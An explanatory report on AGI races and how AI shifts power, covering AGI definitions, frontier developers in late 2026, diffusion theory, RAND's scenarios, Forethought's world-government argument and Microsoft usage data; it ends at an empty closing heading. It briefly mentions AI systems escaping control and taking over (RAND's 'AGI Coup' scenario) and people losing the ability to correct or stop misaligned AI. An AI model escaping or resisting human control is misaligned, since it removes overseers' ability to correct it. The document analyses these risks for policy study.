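# How widely used AI models shift power, and the race among several AGI developers

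## What a race to AGI means and who is in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks. A race to AGI is a contest in which companies or states act mainly to build it first, because they believe the winner will gain wealth, military strength or political influence over the rest. Capable AI can also shift power more slowly through ordinary use, as businesses, armies and ministries come to depend on particular models, and the firms and countries that supply those models gain income and leverage.

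### AGI and superintelligence

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, defines it loosely as AI systems that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The choice of definition affects when AGI can be said to have arrived. OpenAI announced the start of an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Yet the 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasters have since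 moved their estimates considerably earlier, but a date for AGI still means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual account of how AGI might lead to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. Systems write the code and run the experiments for the next generation, which then does the same work better, and the cycle repeats. The loop could also include designing and manufacturing chips. If it ran fast, a developer that started a few months ahead could end up very far ahead, perhaps with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Much of the case for racing rests on that possibility. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and daily practice.

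Early parts of the loop may already exist. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest leading model, "High" for AI self-improvement in its own risk framework, making it the first model the company has deployed externally to reach that level. The rating is OpenAI's judgment of its own product and doesn't show how fast the loop would run.

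### The developers at the end of 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Training one takes a great deal of compute (chips and processing time), and so does running it for millions of users. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and whoever has that file can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access through an app or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download. Some developers also restrict a model, or its riskier functions, to customers they have approved.

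Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running one can require specialized hardware. *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF, reports that the file for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialized Nvidia cards. Developers who publish weights usually don't publish the training data or methods.

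The main American developers are these:

- Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all users, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's safeguards send many questions in those fields to less capable models, as the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, sets out.
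- OpenAI keeps the weights of its frontier models private. It offers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol through ChatGPT, its coding tool and its programming interface, with tighter limits on help with hacking.
- Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity companies first, as Moon (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*, reports. On November 10 it opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, in the words of Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The weights stay with Google, which publishes those of its smaller Gemma models.
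- Meta does both. Businesses can rent its Muse models through cloud providers, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), and in October the company published the weights of one version. The announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), carries the company's own ranking in its title.
- xAI, Elon Musk's company, sells access to its Grok models and has published the weights of some older ones.

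In China:

- Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. Very large operators need a separate agreement with the company.
- DeepSeek, Zhipu (maker of the GLM models) and Xiaomi publish weights for their leading models.
- Alibaba promised in the summer to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its top model at the time. Three months later it put out a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, by subscription only and with no plan to open it, as OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a comparison of three Chinese firms, describes.
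- Tencent has promised the weights of its new Hy4 without giving a date. Baidu has published a base version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which developers have to train further before it works as a chatbot.

Europe's best-known independent developer is Mistral AI of Paris, which has published the weights of many of its models and sells access to others. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

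American developers generally release closed models and Chinese developers open ones, but there are important exceptions. Meta publishes weights, and Alibaba released one of the eight closed models that TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's roundup, lists for November 9 to 18. The strongest systems are closed and American. In late November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

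### Being first and being widely used

A developer or a state can seek power by building the most capable system before anyone else. It can also do so through diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, by having its systems used in more places than its rivals'. The two aims compete for compute, since a chip serving customers can't be used to train the next model at the same time.

Some writers hold that being first could be enough, because a state with superintelligence could simply take over. CNAS more cautiously argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. The system would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. On this view, the value of being first depends partly on wide use. Which view is right depends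 on whether there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly. If there is, the leader may not need the slow work of adoption. Otherwise, a country that uses the second-best models throughout its factories and ministries could do better than one that uses the best model in only a few laboratories.

Moonshot's experience in July 2026 shows why a firm might give a frontier model away. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its compute. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other organizations host the model on their own machines, so its use can grow far beyond what Moonshot's chips could serve. A firm that does this mostly gives up the power a closed supplier has to raise its fees, change the model or cut a customer off. In return,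 it may gain developers who know its models and build on them. Chip makers can gain too. Huawei, for example, said that its Ascend chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day the weights came out.

The Chinese state presents open weights as a service to poorer countries. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) contrasts open weights with a Western "oligopoly" and cites data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year. Xinhua is a state news agency making its government's case, so its framing is less trustworthy than the download figure, which comes from an American platform. But downloads are weak evidence of use, because a company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, and some downloaded models may never be run.

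### Races of firms and races of states

Competition among firms in one country is much like competition in other industries, but faster. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted twelve model launches by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to November 18, and 44 over the year (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). On November 9 Anthropic cut the price of its top model to $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, a fifth below those of its predecessor. The firms compete for customers, investors and staff, and a loser can go bankrupt or sell itself to a rival. They all answer to a government that can inspect them, fine them or order them to stop.

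States have no authority above them. When one government acts to protect itself, another can see a threat and arm in response, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. A state that thinks it is losing can use means that firms do not have, including war. American politicians and executives already talk of a race with China, although CNAS finds that China's AI community does not treat AGI as its guiding aim the way Silicon Valley does.

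The rivalry between states and the competition between firms affect each other. The US government limits Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, which changes how firms compete. Firms also influence the rivalry between states when executives ask for lighter regulation by arguing that a foreign rival will otherwise win. The two contests are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one may not affect the other. If the United States put all its frontier training into a centralized project, meaning that only one project in a country or bloc trains the most capable models, the contest among American firms to build AGI would end. The contest with China would continue and might intensify, because a national project is easier to mistake for a weapons program. The question of whether there is one project or several therefore has to be considered separately for each country and for the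 world.

### Two disputed claims

One claim is that several AGI projects are safer for society than one, because a single project risks power concentration, the gathering of economic, political or military power in few hands. Whoever ran the only project would control a technology that everyone else needed, and no competitor could expose abuses or offer customers an alternative. In a multipolar world, which has several independent developers of comparable strength, each developer limits what the others can do.

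The opposing claim is that having several competitors makes disaster more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue this about states and name three dangers. First, a country that starts a race may lose it. Second, a race may lead to war, because it speeds up the automation of weapons and leaves each side unsure who is stronger. Third, people may lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems whose goals differ from their own. A race makes this more likely because careful testing takes time, and a developer who fears being overtaken has a reason to skip some of it.

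A person can accept both claims without contradiction, since the first is mostly about who holds power over AI and the second is mostly about whether anyone keeps it. That person still faces a trade-off, which depends on how much safety work slows a developer down, whether a lone project would use its lead to be careful or hurry anyway because of a rival abroad, and whether several projects could agree to go slowly together. The last possibility is easy to overlook. Although two developers are enough for a desperate race, several can exist without racing.

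### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a world with undisputed AGI, so all the evidence is indirect. Historians and scenario writers reason from earlier technologies and rivalries. CNAS assumes that AGI is near or already here and describes its method as "informed speculation". Such work is useful for identifying ways AI could change the balance of power, but it is a poor guide to how likely each one is.

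Usage data provide firmer but narrower evidence. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, by OpenAI's economists, reports that weekly requests to the company's frontier models per active business user grew 3.5 times between April and November 2026, against 1.4 times for all requests. This shows that paying customers want the strongest models. However, the sample contains only OpenAI's customers, and heavy use is not the same as leverage over the user.

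A case report on a single episode, such as a firm withholding a model from the public, can prove that something is possible but not that it is common. Measurements allow comparison across many models if someone independent makes them, but CafeF points out that most scores for the newest Chinese models came from their makers. Even independent scores can shift for reasons unrelated to the models. Tom's Hardware reports that when Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn, Chinese models slipped slightly on the tests it had added. Official documents record what governments and firms have committed to, which may differ from what they do.

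In much of the debate over whether one project or several should develop AGI, writers list the considerations on each side and weigh them. Strategic analysts study war and sabotage in a similar way, but draw more on the history of arms races. This approach can expose bad inferences, but how much weight to give each consideration is still a matter of judgment. Mathematical modelers instead make assumptions, such as that each developer can trade caution for speed and that only the winner gains anything, and derive what the developers would do. Their conclusions can follow with certainty from the assumptions even if the assumptions don't fit any real company.

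Experiments and simulation games put people or AI systems into an invented race and record their choices. The research institute RAND has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers and industry leaders, according to the web page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Games can reveal moves and misunderstandings that no analyst had thought of. However, the players know the stakes aren't real, and there has been no real AGI crisis to compare their behavior with.

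## How a lead in AI could become national power, from history and scenarios

A country that leads in AI still has to turn its lead into wealth, military force or influence abroad. Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan have each led the world in some important technology since the 1700s, but only some of them became the dominant economy as a result, and scholars disagree about why.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

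The older explanation, the leading-sectors theory, is that a country rises by getting ahead in a few new, fast-growing industries. It earns monopoly profits, spends them on further innovation and on its armed forces, and stays dominant until others copy it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who credits a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". According to the IMF's (2024) review of Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized the idea. In the usual telling, Britain overtook its rivals after breakthrough inventions transformed its textile and iron industries.

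Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the theory misreads this history. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they change how most industries work. He argues that a country gains most from such a technology by spreading it through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, regardless of who invented it.

Under the leading-sector theory, the gains should come early and in a handful of industries, and the country that innovates first should win. Under the diffusion theory, the gains should take decades and appear in many industries, and the winner may have invented fairly little.

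Ding compares these predictions with three industrial revolutions. For the first, in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, he plays down Britain's cotton mills and famous inventors. France had excellent scientists and inventors too. But Britain had more people who could build, install and repair iron machinery, so machines spread through more of its trades.

In the second, between about 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. The leading-sectors theory would have predicted Germany's rise instead, because German firms dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which factories applied to one product after another, and to the engineering schools that trained people to use them.

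The third case is Japan, which failed to become the leading economy in spite of many Americans' expectations in the 1980s, when Japanese companies were ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips. American businesses put computers to work across more of the economy, and American universities trained far more computer scientists and software engineers. Ding calls this kind of education and training "skill infrastructure". It has to produce large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

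Germany and Japan are the best evidence for Ding's theory, because each had a lead that should have brought it more power according to the rival theory. But defenders of the rival theory can answer that the United States was much larger than either country, and that American firms led in software and the internet, which were also new sectors. Three cases are too few to settle the question when scholars can also dispute which industries count as "leading".

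Ding claims less than his book's title might suggest. In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, he said the book is not an overarching explanation of why Britain became a great power. It is about how technology enabled Britain to become the economic leader, if technology did drive its rise. Economic leadership here means productivity and efficiency, and a productive country can still choose to have a small army.

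If AI follows Ding's pattern, reaching AGI first matters less than talk of a race suggests. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through society, and AI faces similar bottlenecks, such as developing useful products and training people to use them. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3 percent a year, but it changed the world because it continued for decades.

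People who accept the diffusion theory disagree about which country it favors. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China because it has a broader pool of AI engineers and closer ties between universities and firms. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* applies much the same reasoning but concludes that China is probably ahead, citing cheap models and China's 54 percent share of the world's industrial robot installations. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since Ding looks at the institutions that produce engineers and the opinion piece looks at products already in use. Robot installations are only loosely connected with the use of frontier models.

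The historical analogy also has a major gap, because steam engines could not design better steam engines or teach factory owners how to use them. If AGI could write the software, retrain staff and advise managers, diffusion might take years instead of decades, and a country might need few of the engineers who matter so much in Ding's account. We can't tell from earlier industrial revolutions whether this would happen.

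### Five mechanisms and four phases

In *Superpowers and AGI*, written for CNAS, Jacob Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Any gains depend on AGI doing valuable tasks at an acceptable cost.

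Economic growth is the mechanism closest to Ding's subject. A country with AGI could expand its effective workforce by adding chips and robots, without waiting for its population to grow. The size of its lead would depend on how long its rivals took to do the same.

The growth rates in the table are invented for illustration. Two economies start at a size of 100. The leader grows 25 percent a year, far faster than any large economy has grown for long. In one case, the follower keeps growing at 3 percent a year. In the other, its growth rate reaches 25 percent after one year.

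| Years from the start | Leader | Follower stays at 3% | Leader ÷ follower | Follower catches up in growth after one year | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 103 | 1.2 | 103 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 305 | 116 | 2.6 | 251 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 931 | 134 | 6.9 | 767 | 1.2 |

Without diffusion, the leader is about 2.6 times as large as the follower after five years and 6.9 times as large after ten. If the follower reaches the same growth rate after one year, the ratio stays at about 1.2. Each further year of delay multiplies the ratio by 1.21, so a three-year delay leaves it at about 1.8. A one-year head start therefore adds little to the leader's relative size unless something keeps the rival from following, such as a shortage of chips or slow adoption at home.

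The calculation leaves out how the leader might use its one-year lead to make the gap permanent, for instance by buying up scarce inputs or putting its first gains into research that the follower can't match. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself and becomes lasting dominance.

A country could gain influence over information by supplying the AI systems that people in other countries use to read the news, study or deal with their governments. The supplier would have some control over the information those systems give people, but its influence would be weaker if users could switch to another supplier. Stokes recommends that Washington offer other countries an alternative to AGI from authoritarian states, one that is compatible with democracy and doesn't constrain their choices unnecessarily. This advice makes sense only if importing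 countries can still choose a supplier when AGI arrives.

The military value of a lead depends heavily on whether AI favors attack or defense. If AI finds security holes faster than defenders can fix them, the leader could break into a rival's networks almost at will, but the lead would matter much less if defensive tools keep pace. AGI would also need data centers, and Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* includes Stokes's line that these "can be bombed with conventional munitions." He was discussing what the United States might do to China, but American data centers could be bombed too.

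Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, differs from the other mechanisms because it could reduce a state's power without any rival gaining. A country might build AGI first and then lose control of it.

AGI's political effects could also weaken the leading country. Mass unemployment might bring down governments or turn voters against alliances and foreign commitments, so a country could grow richer while losing influence. Stokes wants programs to cushion AGI's effects on society in the United States and abroad.

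He expects the choices facing the two governments to change over four phases. At first both are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then only one has it, and finally both do. While both are still pursuing it, he recommends diplomatic channels and better tracking of the inputs to AGI. He also wants American officials to rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project, a decision that would become urgent once China was close. He thinks the United States should be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

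To act on such a plan, a government has to know which phase it is in. Stokes concedes that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unseen. Disputes over the definition of AGI already make this difficult. OpenAI says an "AGI era" began in September 2026, but under a stricter definition both countries are still in the first phase. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to reach AGI might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

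### RAND's eight scenarios

Stokes concentrates on two states. In the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) also ask what difference it makes whether AGI has one developer or many. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, a stricter definition than CNAS uses, and they assume that it is possible and will be transformative.

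The team drafted a handful of possible futures from academic work and industry statements, then discussed them with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, in 26 interviews. The interviewees repeatedly named centralization as an important influence on the outcome, so it became one axis of the final framework. Because they were less willing to talk about the United States simply "winning" or "losing", the other axis has four outcomes, including one in which AGI weakens both the United States and its adversaries. Combining two degrees of centralization with four outcomes gives eight scenarios.

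| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: the US and its allies share AGI and restrict rivals' access to chips | The New '90s: the US controls the most advanced AGI |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2: China reaches rough parity with the US | Authoritarian Advantage: AGI suits authoritarian rule, and China becomes dominant |
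| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier: AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals | The AGI Coup: AI systems escape control and take over |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears permanent decline and risks war |

The team wrote a short story for every scenario and then listed the assumptions behind it. They drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners look for the assumptions that would ruin a plan if they proved false and watch for signs that those assumptions are failing.

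In the scenario "Cold War 2", the United States and China each try to deny the other chips and research, but both end up with roughly equivalent AGI. AGI remains so expensive that only large firms and states can build it. Each government tries to lock other countries into its own systems. Drones, submarines and hacking tools become more autonomous while the two countries confront each other over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and neither feels able to slow down. The scenario counts as a gain for America's adversaries because parity means that the United States has lost its clear economic and military edge. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more openness about AGI development and unofficial talks among experts could reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

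The scenario "The New '90s" is named after the decade following the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. In it, American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. Because AI is better at finding security holes than at fixing them, the government takes direct control of development and chooses not to spread the technology widely. Other countries are more than a year behind in building comparable systems and several years behind in applying them. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which brings massive growth and military gains, and the United States decides who else gets access.

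Ding's history gives some reason to doubt this combination, since a government that keeps a general-purpose technology out of general use should lose much of the growth it would bring. The scenario avoids this problem because American companies, large and small, develop and deploy AGI from the new data centers. It also assumes that the AGI does what its makers intend, that the government can manage the social disruption, and that adversaries are too weak to respond. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" also begins with a growing American lead, but in it China responds, perhaps by threatening military action to take Taiwan. So whether an American lead ends in dominance or war depends a good deal on what China thinks it can still do about that lead.

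"The Corked Bottle" starts with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Alarmed governments sign a treaty that limits AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centers. The United States and China both sign but secretly continue development. Monitoring is patchy, so each watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a burst of scientific breakthroughs or unusually fast growth. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side has a reason to cheat whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. The table lists the scenario under halted development, but in the story development only slows. The treaty partly works because the warning comes early and AGI remains hard to build. If AGI were cheap to build, the same accident might come too late to keep anyone from getting it.

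These scenarios can't show how likely any of the outcomes is. Pavel and colleagues chose them for the size of their effects and say they are not predictions, so the United States coming out ahead in one of the four doesn't mean it has a one-in-four chance of doing so. Most of the people they interviewed were AI experts, and the team acknowledges that the scenarios may reflect those experts' technical focus and blind spots. The two axes also aren't independent, because cheaper training would produce more developers and governments can reduce the number by restricting chips.

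Scenarios that rest on expert opinion also go out of date. RAND's earlier study, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), drew on technologists, policymakers and scholars, who agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. One scenario still described a surprise Chinese breakthrough, by Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. By 2025 virtually all of the interviewees ranked China second in AI and described its capabilities as significant. A year later the strongest Chinese open-weight model came from Moonshot, which the 2023 scenario doesn't mention.

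The same researchers changed their view of chips, too. In 2023 they wrote that AI lacked obvious inputs that governments could control, and that computing power was widely available to large and small companies. In 2025 they treated chip export controls as one of the main ways to influence how many actors could build AGI. Both judgments looked reasonable at the time.

### The first AGI project as a world government

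The most extreme claim about AI and power is that the first AGI project could end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note its author calls work in progress, makes the argument in two steps.

The first step concerns who controls the AGI. If developers can reliably make it follow instructions, somebody has to write those instructions and decide what happens when they are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would by default control the project's AGI systems and any later systems those systems helped to build.

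The second step is a large intelligence explosion, which turns AGI into superintelligence before others can react. The project might then automate more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly build its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Any of these could give it a decisive strategic advantage. The project would then decide whether to hand power back, for example by publishing the model's weights.

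Forethought calls the list speculative. How far the second step would go depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers. If the project needed chips from a foreign factory and each new generation of AI took a year to build, other governments would have plenty of time to object, and the supplier could refuse to deliver. CNAS's general point also applies here, because even a superintelligent system would need factories and robots before it could automate an economy or equip an army.

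Forethought argues that a private company is the type of AI project least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts out far stronger, can monitor it and can take it over. A government-run project has no such authority above it, though other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment unless they received the model's weights. A consortium of several governments would be harder to restrain, since it would have fewer powerful opponents and could include the whole chip supply chain.

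Even so, Forethought thinks that the possibility of world government makes a consortium of democracies more desirable. It argues that if one project is going to have that much power, the most important thing is to prevent a single ruler from controlling it. A company's AGI might end up controlled by its chief executive. A single government might become authoritarian, but in a consortium the other governments could oppose a member that did. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and doesn't claim that a consortium is the best option overall.

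Forethought would limit the project to democracies partly because it doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and thinks that insisting on one might lead the United States to act alone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in countries likely to join a multilateral project. Finally, it argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This last argument is the most disputable, because the billions of people who would have no vote under the plan may not accept it.

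The coalition would begin with a temporary constitution and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, as Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small states didn't have far more power per person than large ones. Fixed shares would prevent a member from seizing control by rapidly increasing its population, which might be possible if digital people could vote. Forethought admits that the shares could become badly out of proportion over time.

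Countries outside the coalition would have strong reasons to steal the weights, cut corners on safety in a project of their own, or attack. Forethought therefore wants them to receive major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. The assurances may be the hardest part to deliver. If the project gained a decisive strategic advantage, no outside country could force it to keep its promises, and those countries would know this when deciding whether to let it go ahead.

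## What usage data show about which countries and firms gain influence

If Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading a technology through their economies, who uses AI matters a good deal. The widest comparison comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. Microsoft put that share at 18.8 percent worldwide in June 2026, according to *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, came 21st.

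### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft can see some of what people do on Windows computers if they have agreed to share diagnostic data. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how the company turns these records into rates for 147 economies. They start with the share of Windows users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and then adjust for people who have no computer and people who use a phone:

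AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

Many Windows users, particularly in parts of Europe, refuse to share data. When a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, the researchers blend its measured rate of AI use with the world average. Suppose 40 percent of the Windows users who share data in a country use AI, the world average is 20 percent, and people there share data at half the usual rate. The blended figure is 30 percent. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but it also pulls the figure for a high-use country toward the world average.

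The adjustment for phones is less reliable. Misra and colleagues assume that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their internet use. They also assume that someone who uses AI on a computer is no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. If 10 percent of a population use AI on a computer and 15 percent on a phone, the method adds the two and subtracts an overlap of 1.5 percent, giving 23.5 percent. If all the computer users also used AI on their phones, the true figure would be 15 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they may overstate use, but they expect the error to be slight.

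The figures don't show how much people use AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that their threshold of 90 minutes a month applies to all the activity Microsoft tracks, not just AI use. The threshold is meant to exclude people who hardly use their computers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) misreads the figures as a count of people who spend at least 90 minutes a month with AI.

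Some national figures are regional averages, which Microsoft uses for countries where it has too little data. This is why Nigeria, Ghana and ten other West African countries all had an estimated usage rate of exactly 9.3 percent in late 2025. Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs and business systems, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

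Microsoft sells AI, so it benefits if governments worry about falling behind in using it. Still, no other source covers so many countries with the same method. The trends in Microsoft's data are probably more reliable than the levels, because the errors in a country's estimates are likely to be similar from one quarter to the next.

### Rich countries and poor countries

The 2025 figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for early 2026 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter 2026 figures come from coverage of Microsoft's next release by EFE and the Austrian newspaper Heute (*Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*).

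| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI (%) | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 41.7 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| France | 40.9 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
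| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Microsoft emphasizes the widening gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South, which grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But usage rates rose by nearly the same proportion in both, about 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. Because the South has far more people, the June figures imply that about two thirds of the world's AI users already live there, which helps explain why developers compete for customers in countries with low usage rates.

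Richer countries generally use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's rate of AI use and its GDP per person, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. This is partly because fewer people in poor countries can get online. In early 2026, about 90 percent of people in the North and 66 percent in the South had internet access. Among people with access, about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South used AI, so the gap in AI use shrinks from 12 percentage points to about 7. Electricity, digital skills and the quality of models in local languages may account for some of the rest.

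GeekWire reports that the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, ranks the United Arab Emirates first at 64 percent, Singapore second at 61 and the United States 24th at 28.3. Those are Microsoft's numbers for late 2025, so the Index almost certainly doesn't confirm the rankings independently. The introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a headline adoption figure of nearly 53 percent for generative AI. That is about three times Microsoft's rate for the world, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing.

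### Why the United States builds more than it uses

People can use most leading models over the internet without living near the developer, so there is no strong reason to expect the country that builds the best models to use them most. But easy access abroad doesn't explain why Americans use them less than the French do.

The size of the United States may explain part of its lag. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, AI is harder to introduce across a huge workforce than in a small, centralized economy such as Singapore. But size can't fully explain the lag, since France, Spain and Britain are also large countries and all had rates above 40 percent in early 2026. The divide between American cities and the countryside can't fully explain it either, because American cities also trail France by a wide margin. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*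 reports average use of 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties, only slightly above the national rate.

Public trust might explain the United Arab Emirates' lead in AI use. Its government appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and a survey that Microsoft cites found that about 67 percent of residents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. But Western Europeans were about as distrustful as Americans and still used AI more. Misra and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including education, regulation and how far employers have built AI into work, but don't test them. Why Americans use AI less than Western Europeans remains largely unexplained. Microsoft blends European data with the world average, but this probably didn't cause the gap, because it should make rates in high-use European countries look lower.

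South Korea shows how a foreign model can spread. Its rate of AI use rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 percent in early 2026. Microsoft attributes much of the rise to OpenAI's models getting better at Korean. On a benchmark drawn from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. A craze for cartoon-style images made with ChatGPT also brought in millions of first-time users in the spring of 2025. The government set up a national AI strategy committee that autumn, and it also passed a law to promote and regulate AI, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the rise came from better models and how much from policy.

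Korea became the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, after the United States. Using ChatGPT may have made Koreans more productive, but the subscription income went to an American company. National adoption rates don't measure how the gains are split between the country that uses a model and the country that supplies it.

Japan followed a similar course. Accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51 percent with earlier models to over 90 percent with recent ones, and AI use there grew by 3.4 percentage points in early 2026, compared with 1.5 worldwide. If better language skills caused this growth, developers may win more users abroad by training on neglected languages than by topping English-language benchmarks.

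### Two counts of China's users

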